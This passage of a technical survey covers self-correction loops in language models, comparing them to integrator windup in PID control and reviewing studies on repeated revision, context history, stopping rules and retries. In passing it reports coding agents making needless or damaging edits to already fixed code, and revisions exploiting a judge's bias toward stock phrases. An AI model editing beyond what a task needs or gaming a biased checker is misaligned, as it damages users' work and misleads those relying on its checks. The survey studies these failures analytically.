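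When the researchers shifted the activity away from "bug" at layer 22, the model stopped editing, so it neither fixed nor broke any program. In a separate example with a stronger shift, the model declared the text correct in a program that prints "Hello, Word!", although it had fixed the typo without the shift. Shifting the activity toward "bug" led to slightly more rounds of editing, but the model also tried to replace lines that didn't exist, which ended some runs early.

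The direction comes from the model's own verdicts, so it tracks the model's verdict on whether there is a bug rather than whether there actually is one. Shifting it all the way makes the model accept everything, which reduces its discrimination (J) to 0. This prevents damage, but not running the loop would do the same. A weaker shift might balance repair and damage better, but the published results don't establish that any does.

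### Repeated polishing

A loop with a different task and a stronger model settled much more smoothly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the two earlier ones led by a Wu) had GPT-5.5 polish each of 50 machine learning abstracts ten times. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, 94% did, after an average of 4.7.

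The edits also shrank in a regular way. At temperature 0, the model changed about 6% of the text in the first round and 0.03% in the tenth. At the default temperature, each round's edits were about 40% the size of the previous round's, apart from a remainder of 0.7% that did not shrink. The results were similar for fifteen abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common.

These results also show that temperature 0 was not fully deterministic. All 50 abstracts had reached a fixed point, but four changed in the tenth round, so the same prompt must have left an abstract unchanged in one round and changed it in a later one.

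The instructions probably contributed to the stability by telling GPT-5.5 to revise only where it could make a genuine improvement and to leave already optimal sentences alone. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated polishing tended to alternate between two similar forms, with each version on average 86% similar to the one two rounds earlier. A text that had stopped changing would score 100% on this measure, so the figure alone doesn't prove a cycle, but comparisons between all pairs of versions also pointed to one.

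The effect of the instructions is clearer in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026), which used the same model and files with different instructions. GPT-5.1 revised 230 Java files five times to make them more readable, without seeing earlier versions. With a general request, the share of unchanged lines rose from 45% in the first round to 92% in the fifth. When the request emphasized variable and function names, renaming still affected about 20% of lines in the later rounds.

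### Stable text and better text

A loop settles when the model stops revising the text, which doesn't make the text better than the original. When its activity was shifted away from "bug", Qwen immediately left every program unchanged, including all the incorrect ones.

Peitek and colleagues ran existing unit tests on 154 of their files and found that the share of tests passed fell with each round, by less than 1%. Most of the failures involved unusual cases, such as empty input. The code was therefore becoming more stable but slightly less correct. The researchers did not measure whether it became easier to read.

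Wu and colleagues tested whether revision improved ten abstracts by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of each. The model rated the tenth revision best every time and judged that the technical meaning had survived. This is some evidence that polishing helped, but the sample is small and no human experts checked the verdicts. Somewhat surprisingly, average conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5 after the first revision and then to 5.0 by the tenth, even though the later edits were much smaller. The judge may have been responding to a style that language models share.

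An abstract can also be worded in many equally good ways, whereas adding or removing "+ 1" can break a program. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so comparing them can't show which difference explains why GPT-5.5's loop settled while the bug-fixing loops did so much damage.

### Newer models and larger projects

The bug-fixing experiment tested two small models on programs with a median length of about 40 lines. The models weren't told what each program was meant to do, so they had to guess before they could decide whether it was wrong. A coding agent with a task description and a test suite should do much less damage, so the measured rates shouldn't be applied to one.

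Larger models also tend to make needless edits. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that were already fixed. The agents had the full project and could run its code, but models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. These were single attempts, and an unnecessary change doesn't always break anything.

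Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was already fixed, helped considerably. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But on 150 tasks where the existing fix was incomplete or wrong, the model wrongly left the code alone in 93.6% of cases with the same instruction, up from 77.3%. Like the shift in Qwen's internal activity, the instruction made the model less likely to edit whether or not an edit was needed.

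## Accumulated history and integrator windup

Giving the model a record of earlier versions of its work may help stop a loop from undoing its own changes, but a record of the past can also mislead a controller. Engineers call one such problem integrator windup. An agent may have a similar problem when its context (the text in its prompt) fills up with failed attempts.

### A controller that adds up its errors

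A controller that responds only to the current error often stops short of its target. Suppose a pump has to keep a tank at a level of 10, and in each step it raises the level by half the remaining error. If the tank leaks 0.3 per step, the level settles at 9.4, where the pump adds as much as the tank loses. Boyd's heated plate stayed slightly too cold for the same reason.

Integral control removes this shortfall by adding up the errors over time and including the sum in the command:

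command = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × sum of errors

The sum grows as long as the level is below 10 and settles at 3, when 0.1 × 3 replaces the 0.3 that leaks out and the error is zero. Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, where the I stands for this integral. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID.

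The sum causes trouble when the pump can't carry out the command. Suppose the tank starts empty and doesn't leak, and the pump can raise or lower the level by at most 1 per step.

| Step | Level | Error | Sum of errors | Command | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 55 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 15 | −5 | 40 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 17 | 16 | −6 | 34 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
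| 18 | 16.4 | −6.4 | 27.6 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

At step 11 the level is at the target, but the sum has grown to 55 because the pump has been at its limit. The pump keeps raising the level until negative errors have cancelled enough of the sum. The level peaks at 16.4 and takes another ten steps to return to within half a unit of the target. Calerga's *PID Windup* explains that the feedback loop is broken while the equipment is at its limit. Here, commands of 6 and 7 have the same effect on the pump.

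Engineers call the remedies for windup "anti-windup." IEEE's *Windup* describes two. Conditional integration stops adding to the sum while the command is beyond the limit, which lowers the peak in this example from 16.4 to 10.2. Back-calculation reduces the sum according to the gap between the controller's command and the equipment's actual response. WPILib's *Common Control Loop Tuning Issues*, a guide for robot builders, also suggests capping the sum or resetting it to zero when the output is far from the target. A cap of 10 would hold the peak at about 11.5.

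Resetting the sum does harm if the sum is still compensating for a disturbance. In the leaking tank, the sum of 3 is the controller's only record of the leak. If something resets it to zero, the level sags until the sum has built up again.

### An agent's context as the sum

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass, but the fault is in a settings file it isn't allowed to edit. Each round adds another failed patch and the same error message to its context. When the user then allows it to edit the file, a one-line change would be enough, but the agent may still build on its earlier workarounds or rewrite code that was fine. The missing permission corresponds to the pump's limit, the context to the sum, and the needless changes to the overshoot.

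The comparison is loose, because a context doesn't add up errors the way an integrator does. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a sum, but a complaint that a text is too long and a later complaint that it is too short both stay in the context until something deletes or compresses them. The sum also affects the command in a fixed proportion, whereas ten complaints may influence a model no more than one. A context also contains information that a sum lacks, such as which fixes the agent has already tried.

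A direct test would block an agent for a varying number of rounds, restore its permission, and measure how much needless work follows. The experiments below don't do this, but they do test two parts of the comparison: whether accumulated text changes what a model does next, and whether removing it helps.

### Repetition with the history in view

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tested models that had up to eight revisions to meet exact requirements, with all earlier drafts and feedback kept in the prompt. Even so, 84.8% of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. On exact-length tasks, 55.4% of failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row, and 13.6% ended in a repeating cycle of two to four drafts.

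A model that sees the history can therefore still fall into the fixed points and cycles found in loops without memory. This failure also looks different from windup, in which the controller commands too much action, because a model that returns the same draft makes no correction.

Runs with more repetition were less likely to succeed later. The researchers took 6,274 exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions and checked which ones succeeded in the next four. After adjusting for the size of the current error, the model and other measured differences, they found that the odds of success for a run made up entirely of repeats were about 5% of the odds for a run without any. For example, if a run without repeats had a 50% chance of success, a run of only repeats would have a chance of about 4.5%.

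This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a task the model can't do could cause both. It also doesn't show that the history causes the repetition.

### Clearing the history

To test the effect of the history directly, the researchers continued runs from a repeated draft in two ways, with the same number of revisions left in each. One continuation kept the whole dialogue, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. The table shows how clearing the history changed the results, in percentage points. "Escape" means that the next draft differed from every earlier one.

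| Model and task | Repeated drafts tested | Change in escape | Change in final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exact length | 83 | +42.2 | +10.8 |
| GLM-4 9B, exact length | 120 | +49.2 | +5.0 |
| Falcon-H1 7B, words in set positions | 111 | +36.0 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sentence length | 45 | +33.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, sentence length | 180 | −31.7 | +0.6 |
| Falcon-H1 7B, words ending sentences | 71 | −60.6 | −1.4 |

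On the exact-length tasks, clearing the dialogue history changed the drafts and also made the next edit go in the right direction more often, by 32.5 points for Llama and 25.0 for GLM.

Most runs still failed with a cleared history, although Llama's successes rose from 9 to 18 out of 83 and GLM's from 4 to 10 out of 120. Llama's gain could be due to chance. The published statistics imply that 14 of its runs succeeded only with a cleared history and five only with the full one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if clearing had no effect. The researchers had also used earlier runs to choose which drafts to include (Llama's overlong ones and GLM's short ones), so the gains may not extend to other drafts.

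Freezing the sum removed almost all of the pump's overshoot, but clearing a model's history does not fix its other weaknesses, such as its tendency to ignore small errors or correct them by the wrong amount.

The declines in escape occur partly because a model sometimes returns its first draft unchanged at the first revision. Clearing the history then produces a prompt with the same task, draft and feedback as the one that led to the repeat, so a model that always picks the most likely next word should give the same answer again. Keeping the full history at least makes the prompt different. When the researchers excluded these cases, some of the declines turned into gains, including Qwen's on sentence length.

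A small pilot with 60 of GLM's repeated drafts tested whether keeping part of the history would work better. The model escaped in 10.0% of cases with the full history, 25.0% with the last two rounds, 51.7% with only the last round, and 66.7% with no history. But final successes rose only from zero to three of the 60.

Results on programming are similar. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair their programs, with either a critique alone or the full history of earlier refinements. The full history did not raise the share of programs that recovered, and on a set of competition problems it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points.

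With the full history, about 49% of the programs that never recovered stayed exactly the same for all ten attempts, compared with 38% with the critique alone. The history may have made models more likely to get stuck, but they often got stuck without it.

The task mattered much more. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Clearing the context is unlikely to help a model that can't solve the problem at all. The first repair accounted for 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed.

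### Old answers in new ones

The closest match to windup comes from conversations in which a model answers too early and then has to adapt. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take someone to get ready for a snowball fight, and later mentions how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six types of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they got the full instructions at once.

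The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer and then kept parts of it after the user supplied the real ones. By the end of a conversation, their answers had also grown to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. As with the pump, what had built up earlier kept affecting the output after its cause was gone.

On coding and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Some of this gap may come from differences between the problems, which the comparison doesn't control for.

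A second comparison isolates the effect of the conversation better. Laban and colleagues tested two models on four of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list in a new conversation, but 76.6 when it received them one at a time and then saw them all restated at the end. GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 and 66.5. In both conditions the final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the scores.

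That conversation included the user's messages and the model's answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Li and colleagues who studied test repair) separated the two in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its last reply again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which still did worse when the instructions came in pieces.

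Removing the replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1, because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The break-even rule for a round of revision also applies here. At these rates, removing the replies helps on average if fewer than about 78% of the conversations would succeed with the replies left in. Here 69% did, and removing the replies raised the figure to about 75%.

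Clearing an agent's earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2's average across all tasks fell by 0.149, while the other four models' averages rose.

The gains came from removing what the old replies said, not from shortening the prompt. On a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared once.

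Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six replies to try, so some improvements may have been luck. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time, even at temperature 0.

On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation did almost nothing to predict whether replacing it would help. A rule that keeps only the most recent replies will therefore discard some useful ones and keep some harmful ones.

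### Summaries, fresh contexts and stored lessons

Each anti-windup method has a rough counterpart for agents. Capping the sum resembles keeping only the last few rounds, and resetting it resembles starting a fresh context. Freezing it resembles not recording further failures while the agent cannot act. Summaries and stored lessons have no exact equivalent in the pump's controller, because they keep some of the information in the history and drop the rest.

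*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these options on real chat logs, using four models, including GPT-5.2, with GPT-5 judging the answers. (This is not the Huang group that published the 2023 study of self-correction.) Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary used about an eighth of the context and often worked as well as keeping the full text, sometimes better. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality a little, and deleting everything before the current request lowered it a lot.

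In one of their examples, a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data, then told the model to switch to another. The model copied a setting from the old code that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. It wrote a correct program when it couldn't see the old code. A summary could have described the purpose of the earlier code without including the setting.

These conversations differ from a self-correction loop in two ways that favor short histories. Models could answer 36.4% of the later requests without any history, whereas an agent repairing a program nearly always needs the current version. The earlier replies in the main test came from the chat logs, so the models were mostly reading other models' words instead of their own.

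Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. This keeps the user's instructions and drops the model's answers. Their experiment with the list of pieces supports the advice, since the full list in a new conversation worked almost as well as the original instructions. But GPT-4o had drafted those pieces from the complete instructions, and the researchers had reviewed and, where needed, edited them. A model summarizing a conversation it has lost track of may leave something out or include its own guesses.

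Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already summarize old parts of a conversation when the context is nearly full, but an agent can get stuck long before then.

In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) propose starting fresh once further repairs have become much less effective. They fit a curve in which effectiveness falls by the same percentage with each attempt. On HumanEval, effectiveness halved after about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and after 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder. They report that well-timed fresh starts can make debugging effective again.

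Models may fix the easy bugs first and leave the hard ones for later attempts, so the history isn't necessarily the cause of the decline. Their fresh start removes the faulty program as well as the conversation, so any gain could come from making a new attempt rather than from clearing the context. The resets in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* kept the current draft, which makes them a better test of the history's effect.

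Agents store lessons to keep what they learned from a failure without keeping the failed attempt. Reflexion's notes work this way in household tasks. *Feedback That Backfires* found that a failed tool call in the prompt made models more likely to repeat the call, a problem that such notes could also avoid.

However, a lesson can be wrong, and a short note may be more persuasive than a long record of failures. In the example of the settings file, an agent might note that changing the setting doesn't work when it was never allowed to make the change. It could then avoid the correct fix even after getting permission. Back-calculation corrects the sum using what the equipment actually did. Similarly, the agent should record that the edit was blocked and that the fix is still untested.

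## When to stop, roll back or start afresh

After each check, an agent can keep its current output, revise it, return to an earlier version or begin again. The best choice depends on what went wrong and how reliable the checker is.

### Retrying a failed request

Repeating an identical request makes sense after a temporary fault. If a server drops one request in five at random, the chance that three tries all fail is less than 1%. But if the request lacks a required email address, the server will reject it every time.

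The tianpan.co blog post *The Agent That Burned an Hour Re-Trying the Same 400 Error* sorts errors by the status codes that web servers return. After a code such as 503 (service unavailable), the program should usually wait and then send the same request again. After codes such as 400 (bad request) and 404 (not found), it should send a different request. Code 429 (too many requests) can mean either that a short wait is enough or that a monthly quota has run out, so the program has to read the details of the error.

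The post recommends that the harness refuse any call identical to one that has already failed. This catches an agent that writes "I need to include the email field" and then leaves it out again. The rule needs exceptions, such as rerunning the same tests after an edit, where the command is identical but the code has changed. A timeout doesn't prove that a request failed, so resending a payment after one could charge a customer twice.

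Agents often repeat themselves in benchmarks. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that about 21% of one web-browsing agent's actions were repeats, compared with 19% for an agent that planned all its steps in advance. Both agents halt if they repeat an action more than three times without the page changing. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific tools, models responded to a median of only 32.9% of error signals and avoided identical repetition in 35.7% of cases. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a way to search an agent's source code, before it runs, for loops that can trigger costly actions without an effective limit.

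*Feedback That Backfires* compared several ways to stop small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, from repeating a failed call. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the prompt that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong worked much better, and it eliminated exact repeats when the model always chose the most likely next token.

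Stopping hopeless runs early can save a lot of money, because failed runs tend to be long. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model to read a coding agent's recent steps and predict failure. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, this monitor stopped 13.4% of runs and saved 20.4% of all tokens. About a quarter of the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the share of tasks solved fell by roughly 3 percentage points.

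### Deciding on one more repair

VRR-Stop is a stopping rule that Wu and colleagues proposed in their study of noisy checkers. (VRR stands for verify-repair-repeat.) It uses the repair rate α, the damage rate β and the checker's rates of false acceptance, ρ0, and false rejection, ρ1. Each round has four steps:

1. Start with a belief b, the estimated probability that the current output is correct. In the first round, this is the model's usual accuracy.
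2. Have the checker vote eight times on the output, and update b.
3. Calculate the expected gain from one more repair, (1 − b)α − bβ.
4. Repair the output if the gain is positive. Otherwise, keep the output and stop.

The update in step 2 uses Bayes' rule. If S of the eight votes accept the output, then:

new b = b(1 − ρ1)^S ρ1^(8 − S) / [b(1 − ρ1)^S ρ1^(8 − S) + (1 − b)ρ0^S (1 − ρ0)^(8 − S)]

The first term in the brackets is the probability that the output is correct and gets these votes, and the second is the probability that it is wrong and gets them.

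In the altered GSM8K test, Wu and colleagues changed the reviser's copy of each problem. Qwen2.5-3B started with 70% accuracy, and the measured rates were α = 0.320, β = 0.786, ρ0 = 0.364 and ρ1 = 0.177. The table shows what the rule does in the first round.

| Accepting votes | Belief that the answer is correct | Expected change from a repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 4% | +27 points | Repair |
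| 4 of 8 | 27% | +2 points | Repair |
| 5 of 8 | 75% | −51 points | Keep |
| 6 of 8 | 96% | −74 points | Keep |

With four accepting votes, the gain is 0.732 × 0.320 − 0.268 × 0.786, or about 0.024. The repair raises the belief by that amount to 29%, and the next eight votes start from there. The gain is positive whenever b, the belief before the repair, is below the accuracy ceiling, α/(α + β), which is 28.9% here.

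### How well the stopping rule works

On this test, VRR-Stop reached 72.2% accuracy with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem, while always running five rounds of repair gave 11.6%. The 60.6-point difference mostly shows how harmful the altered repairs were. Making no repairs gave 70.0%, and VRR-Stop's 2.2-point advantage over that could be due to chance.

A simple majority vote did almost as well, with 69.0%. In the first round, the rule in the table is a majority vote, since it keeps any answer with at least five accepting votes. When Wu and colleagues gave the rule the true rates instead of estimates, it scored 69.4%.

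The estimated rates worked better than the true ones, apparently because they happened to understate the false acceptance rate by about 0.19. With that error and the other rates unchanged, four accepting votes imply a 71% chance that the answer is correct, so the rule keeps it. This bias towards keeping answers helped because repairs were so damaging here. The rule also treats the eight votes as independent, although the checker probably repeats some of its mistakes, so the probabilities it calculates can be too confident even with the true rates.

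Wu and colleagues estimated α and β from at most 300 pairs of outputs, each pair labeled right or wrong before and after a repair. They estimated the checker's error rates without labels, from how its repeated votes clustered. This works only if the votes vary, so a test suite that always gives the same result needs labeled examples instead. The rule got the sign of the gain wrong in 1.6% of decisions with 50 samples and 0.2% with 300. A team would have to measure the rates again after changing the model, the checker or the kind of task.

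The table compares final accuracy in five settings. BFCL is a benchmark of software tool calls. VRR-Guard is a fallback for when the rates are unreliable.

| Model and task | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, altered | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, altered | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
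| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, altered | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL single calls | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In the first row, where repair helps, stopping early loses 3 points. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the choice of rule made no detectable difference, because repairs fixed or broke less than 5% of the outputs they could have changed.

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The model rejected 60.9% of correct answers, but the estimated rate was only 7.7%. VRR-Stop therefore treated a few rejections as strong evidence that an answer was wrong, and sent correct answers to a reviser that made 94% of them wrong. More data made the estimate worse, because the votes on right and wrong answers looked almost the same. A small labeled sample would have revealed the problem by showing whether the checker accepted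 correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Keeping the best version so far

VRR-Guard doesn't need estimates of the rates. It keeps the first output and replaces it only if a revision gets at least five more of the eight votes. The loop can continue to generate revisions, but it returns the version it has kept.

The margin matters most when the checker is weak. Suppose Llama-3-8B's first draft is correct and all five revisions are wrong. The model's checker accepts a correct answer 39.1% of the time and a wrong one 35.8% of the time. If the votes are independent, the draft has about a 31% chance of getting at least as many votes as every revision. With the five-vote margin, the chance of keeping the draft through all five rounds is at least 97%.

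In the experiment, keeping the version with the most votes gave about 34% accuracy without a margin and 79.3% with one. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five after trying different values on the same seven settings they report, so it may work less well elsewhere. The margin also blocks some good revisions, which is why VRR-Guard scored 6.5 points lower than five fixed repairs when repair was helpful.

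A margin protects against chance, but not against a checker that systematically favors a certain kind of output. If a judge gives extra credit for stock phrases, a revision full of them may win all eight votes every time. Trying more revisions then makes the problem worse, because each one is another chance to exploit the judge's bias.

Keeping the highest-scoring version is safe even with a biased judge, as long as the judge's bias differs between any two versions by less than their quality does. Suppose version A deserves 7 points and version B deserves 6. A judge that adds one point to both still ranks A first, but one that adds two points only to B ranks B first, 8 to 7.

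A constant error can still change the ranking when the task has a target. If the target is 500 words, a word counter that skips 40 words of headings would count a 540-word text as 500 and a 500-word text as 460, so the loop would keep the wrong one.

If a loop measures every version exactly and completely and keeps the best one, another round can't make the result worse and only takes time and money. The gain formula doesn't apply to such a loop, because it assumes that the new version replaces the old one even if the revision did damage. Ordinary test suites come close to this ideal but leave some behavior unchecked. When two versions pass the same tests, the earlier one is probably safer, since a later edit may have broken something that no test covers.

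### CyberCorrect's stopping and rollback rules

CyberCorrect, from a different group of Wu and colleagues, makes these decisions using its severity score, which combines three signs of error into a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.7 leads to a rewrite from the faulty step onward, and a lower score to a small edit. Its detector also identifies the faulty step and the type of error, which determine the repair instruction.

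After each revision, the system applies these rules:

- If the score has changed by less than 0.05, it stops and returns the latest version.
- If the final answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, it treats this as a cycle and returns the version with the lowest score.
- If the score has risen by more than 0.1, it restores the previous version and continues.
- It makes at most three revisions.

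The first rule tests whether the score is stable, not whether it is low, so a wrong answer that scores 0.64 before and after a revision counts as converged.

CyberCorrect raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8% on the group's own benchmark of 440 reasoning tasks. The best competing method, Chain-of-Verification, reached 73.6%. CyberCorrect's lead was 3.2 points on two public benchmarks, MATH and StrategyQA. The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the system. "Overshoot" is the share of tasks in which a revision raised the severity score by more than 0.1.

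| Version | Accuracy | Overshoot | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Without the error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
| With generic repair instructions | 74.2% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Without the stopping rules | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| Without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |

Finding and describing the error mattered more than stopping or rolling back. Rollback added 2.7 points, or about 12 tasks.

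The full system made 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification and 5 for a majority vote, which scored 67.5%. The published results don't include a majority vote with about 15 samples, so it's unclear whether the full system uses the extra calls better than voting would. A reduced version with one of the three detection methods and at most two revisions scored 77.9% with 7.3 calls, which suggests that most of the advantage doesn't depend on the extra calls.

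The overshoot figures are weaker evidence of damage than they seem, because they come from the system's own error score. Wu and colleagues describe overshoot as damage to the output, but the score can worsen after a correct revision or improve after a damaging one. In a sample of 100 tasks, its correlation with human ratings of severity was 0.71, so it is informative but far from exact. Rollback also replaces the higher error score with the earlier one, which may remove some cases of overshoot from the record.

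As a rough estimate from the other published figures, CyberCorrect broke about a fifth fewer correct answers than Chain-of-Verification, whereas the overshoot measure shows a 41% reduction. If all methods started from the same answers, 41.6% were wrong at first, and CyberCorrect fixed 68.7% of those. Accuracy would have reached 87.0% if it had broken no correct answers, but it was 79.8%, so it must have broken them on about 7.2% of the tasks. The same calculation gives 9.1% for Chain-of-Verification.

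### Why rollback isn't windup protection

CyberCorrect's rollback restores an earlier output, while windup protection in a PID controller corrects the controller's memory. The two are therefore less alike than Wu and colleagues suggest when they call rollback "directly analogous" to windup protection.

The earlier example of a pump that overfills a tank shows the difference. At step 16, the level is 15, five above the target, and the sum of past errors is 40. Suppose someone drains the tank back to 10 but doesn't reset the sum. The error is now zero, but the command is still 0.1 × 40, or 4, so the pump immediately starts filling the tank at full speed again. Windup protection would have reduced the sum or stopped it from growing.

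CyberCorrect has no such sum. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the model receives the task, the current version and a new instruction in each round, so a long history can't build up. Its rollback is a simple undo, which is useful but solves a different problem.

After a rollback, the published algorithm restores the earlier output and score but not the earlier diagnosis. If the rejected revision had a fault in step 4, the model may next receive an instruction to fix step 4 of the restored version, even though that version's fault is in step 2. Restoring the diagnosis along with the output would avoid this.

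If an agent keeps its whole conversation in the prompt, restoring a file leaves the failed edit and the discussion of it there. This leftover history is the closer parallel to windup. Restoring files also cannot undo actions outside them, such as an email the agent has already sent.

### Repair or a fresh attempt at equal cost

An agent that keeps failing can repair its latest attempt or discard it and start again. A fair comparison counts the tokens each option uses as well as how often it works. If every try has the same chance of success, the average number of tokens per success is the number used in one try divided by that chance. A repair that uses 900 tokens and works 30% of the time averages 3,000 tokens per success. A fresh attempt that uses 300 tokens and works 12% of the time averages 2,500, so it is the better choice even though it fails more often.

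*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) found that repair was often no better than spending the same budget on fresh samples, although GPT-4 gained more from repair than weaker models did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the leading models at the time.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the benefit of feedback from the benefit of another try. Small Qwen2.5-Coder models got up to eight retries on programming problems, stopping once a program passed its tests. One method sent only the original request. Another added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, and a third also added the test results.

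| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program shown | Failed program and test results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

For the smallest model, repair with test results gained 12.2 points over the first attempt, while fresh attempts gained 18.3 points and used about half as many output tokens. Verma could not distinguish any benefit of the test results from chance.

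Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that a model stays close to a program it has just seen. With the failed program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Including solutions to other problems did no measurable harm, so prompt length was probably not the cause. The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts got better, perhaps because better attempts are better starting points for edits.

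Larger models do better with repair than with fresh attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with fresh attempts than with repair (79.9% vs. 76.8%). Repair was better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% vs. 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% vs. 86.0%), and the methods tied for Qwen3 32B. The fresh attempts used a higher temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

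Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but repair stopped at the first success, while resampling drew all five answers for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair generated 236 answers at about 475 tokens each, and resampling generated 820 at about 280 each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and needed 236 answers, it would have used about 67,000 tokens, well below repair's 112,000.

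Even recent models sometimes do better starting from scratch than fixing faulty code. In *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) took 356 incorrect submissions that people had made to the contest site Codeforces and asked GPT-5 models either to fix the code or to solve the problem from scratch. Averaged over all submissions, GPT-5.1 succeeded 96% of the time from scratch and 89% of the time when fixing. The gap was larger for GPT-5-nano, which succeeded 90% of the time from scratch and 76% when fixing.

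The models made a single attempt to repair someone else's code, rather than repeatedly correcting their own. They were told to change as few lines as possible when fixing code, which ruled out a new approach when the original one was wrong. On submissions that needed only small changes, GPT-5.1 did slightly better by fixing the code (95%) than by starting from scratch (93%). The models may also have seen solutions to these problems during training, which would favor starting from scratch.

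*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives another argument for fresh attempts. If retries on SWE-bench Verified were independent and every task were equally hard, 98.6% of tasks should succeed within three attempts, but only 81.2% did. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the context and raise the error rate per step about sevenfold.

Differences between tasks could produce the same gap. Suppose an agent can never solve 18% of the tasks and solves each of the others 93% of the time. It would succeed on 76% of tasks at the first attempt, the same rate the independent model implies, and on 82% within three independent attempts. The totals alone therefore don't show that clearing the context would help.

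### Abandoning a run partway

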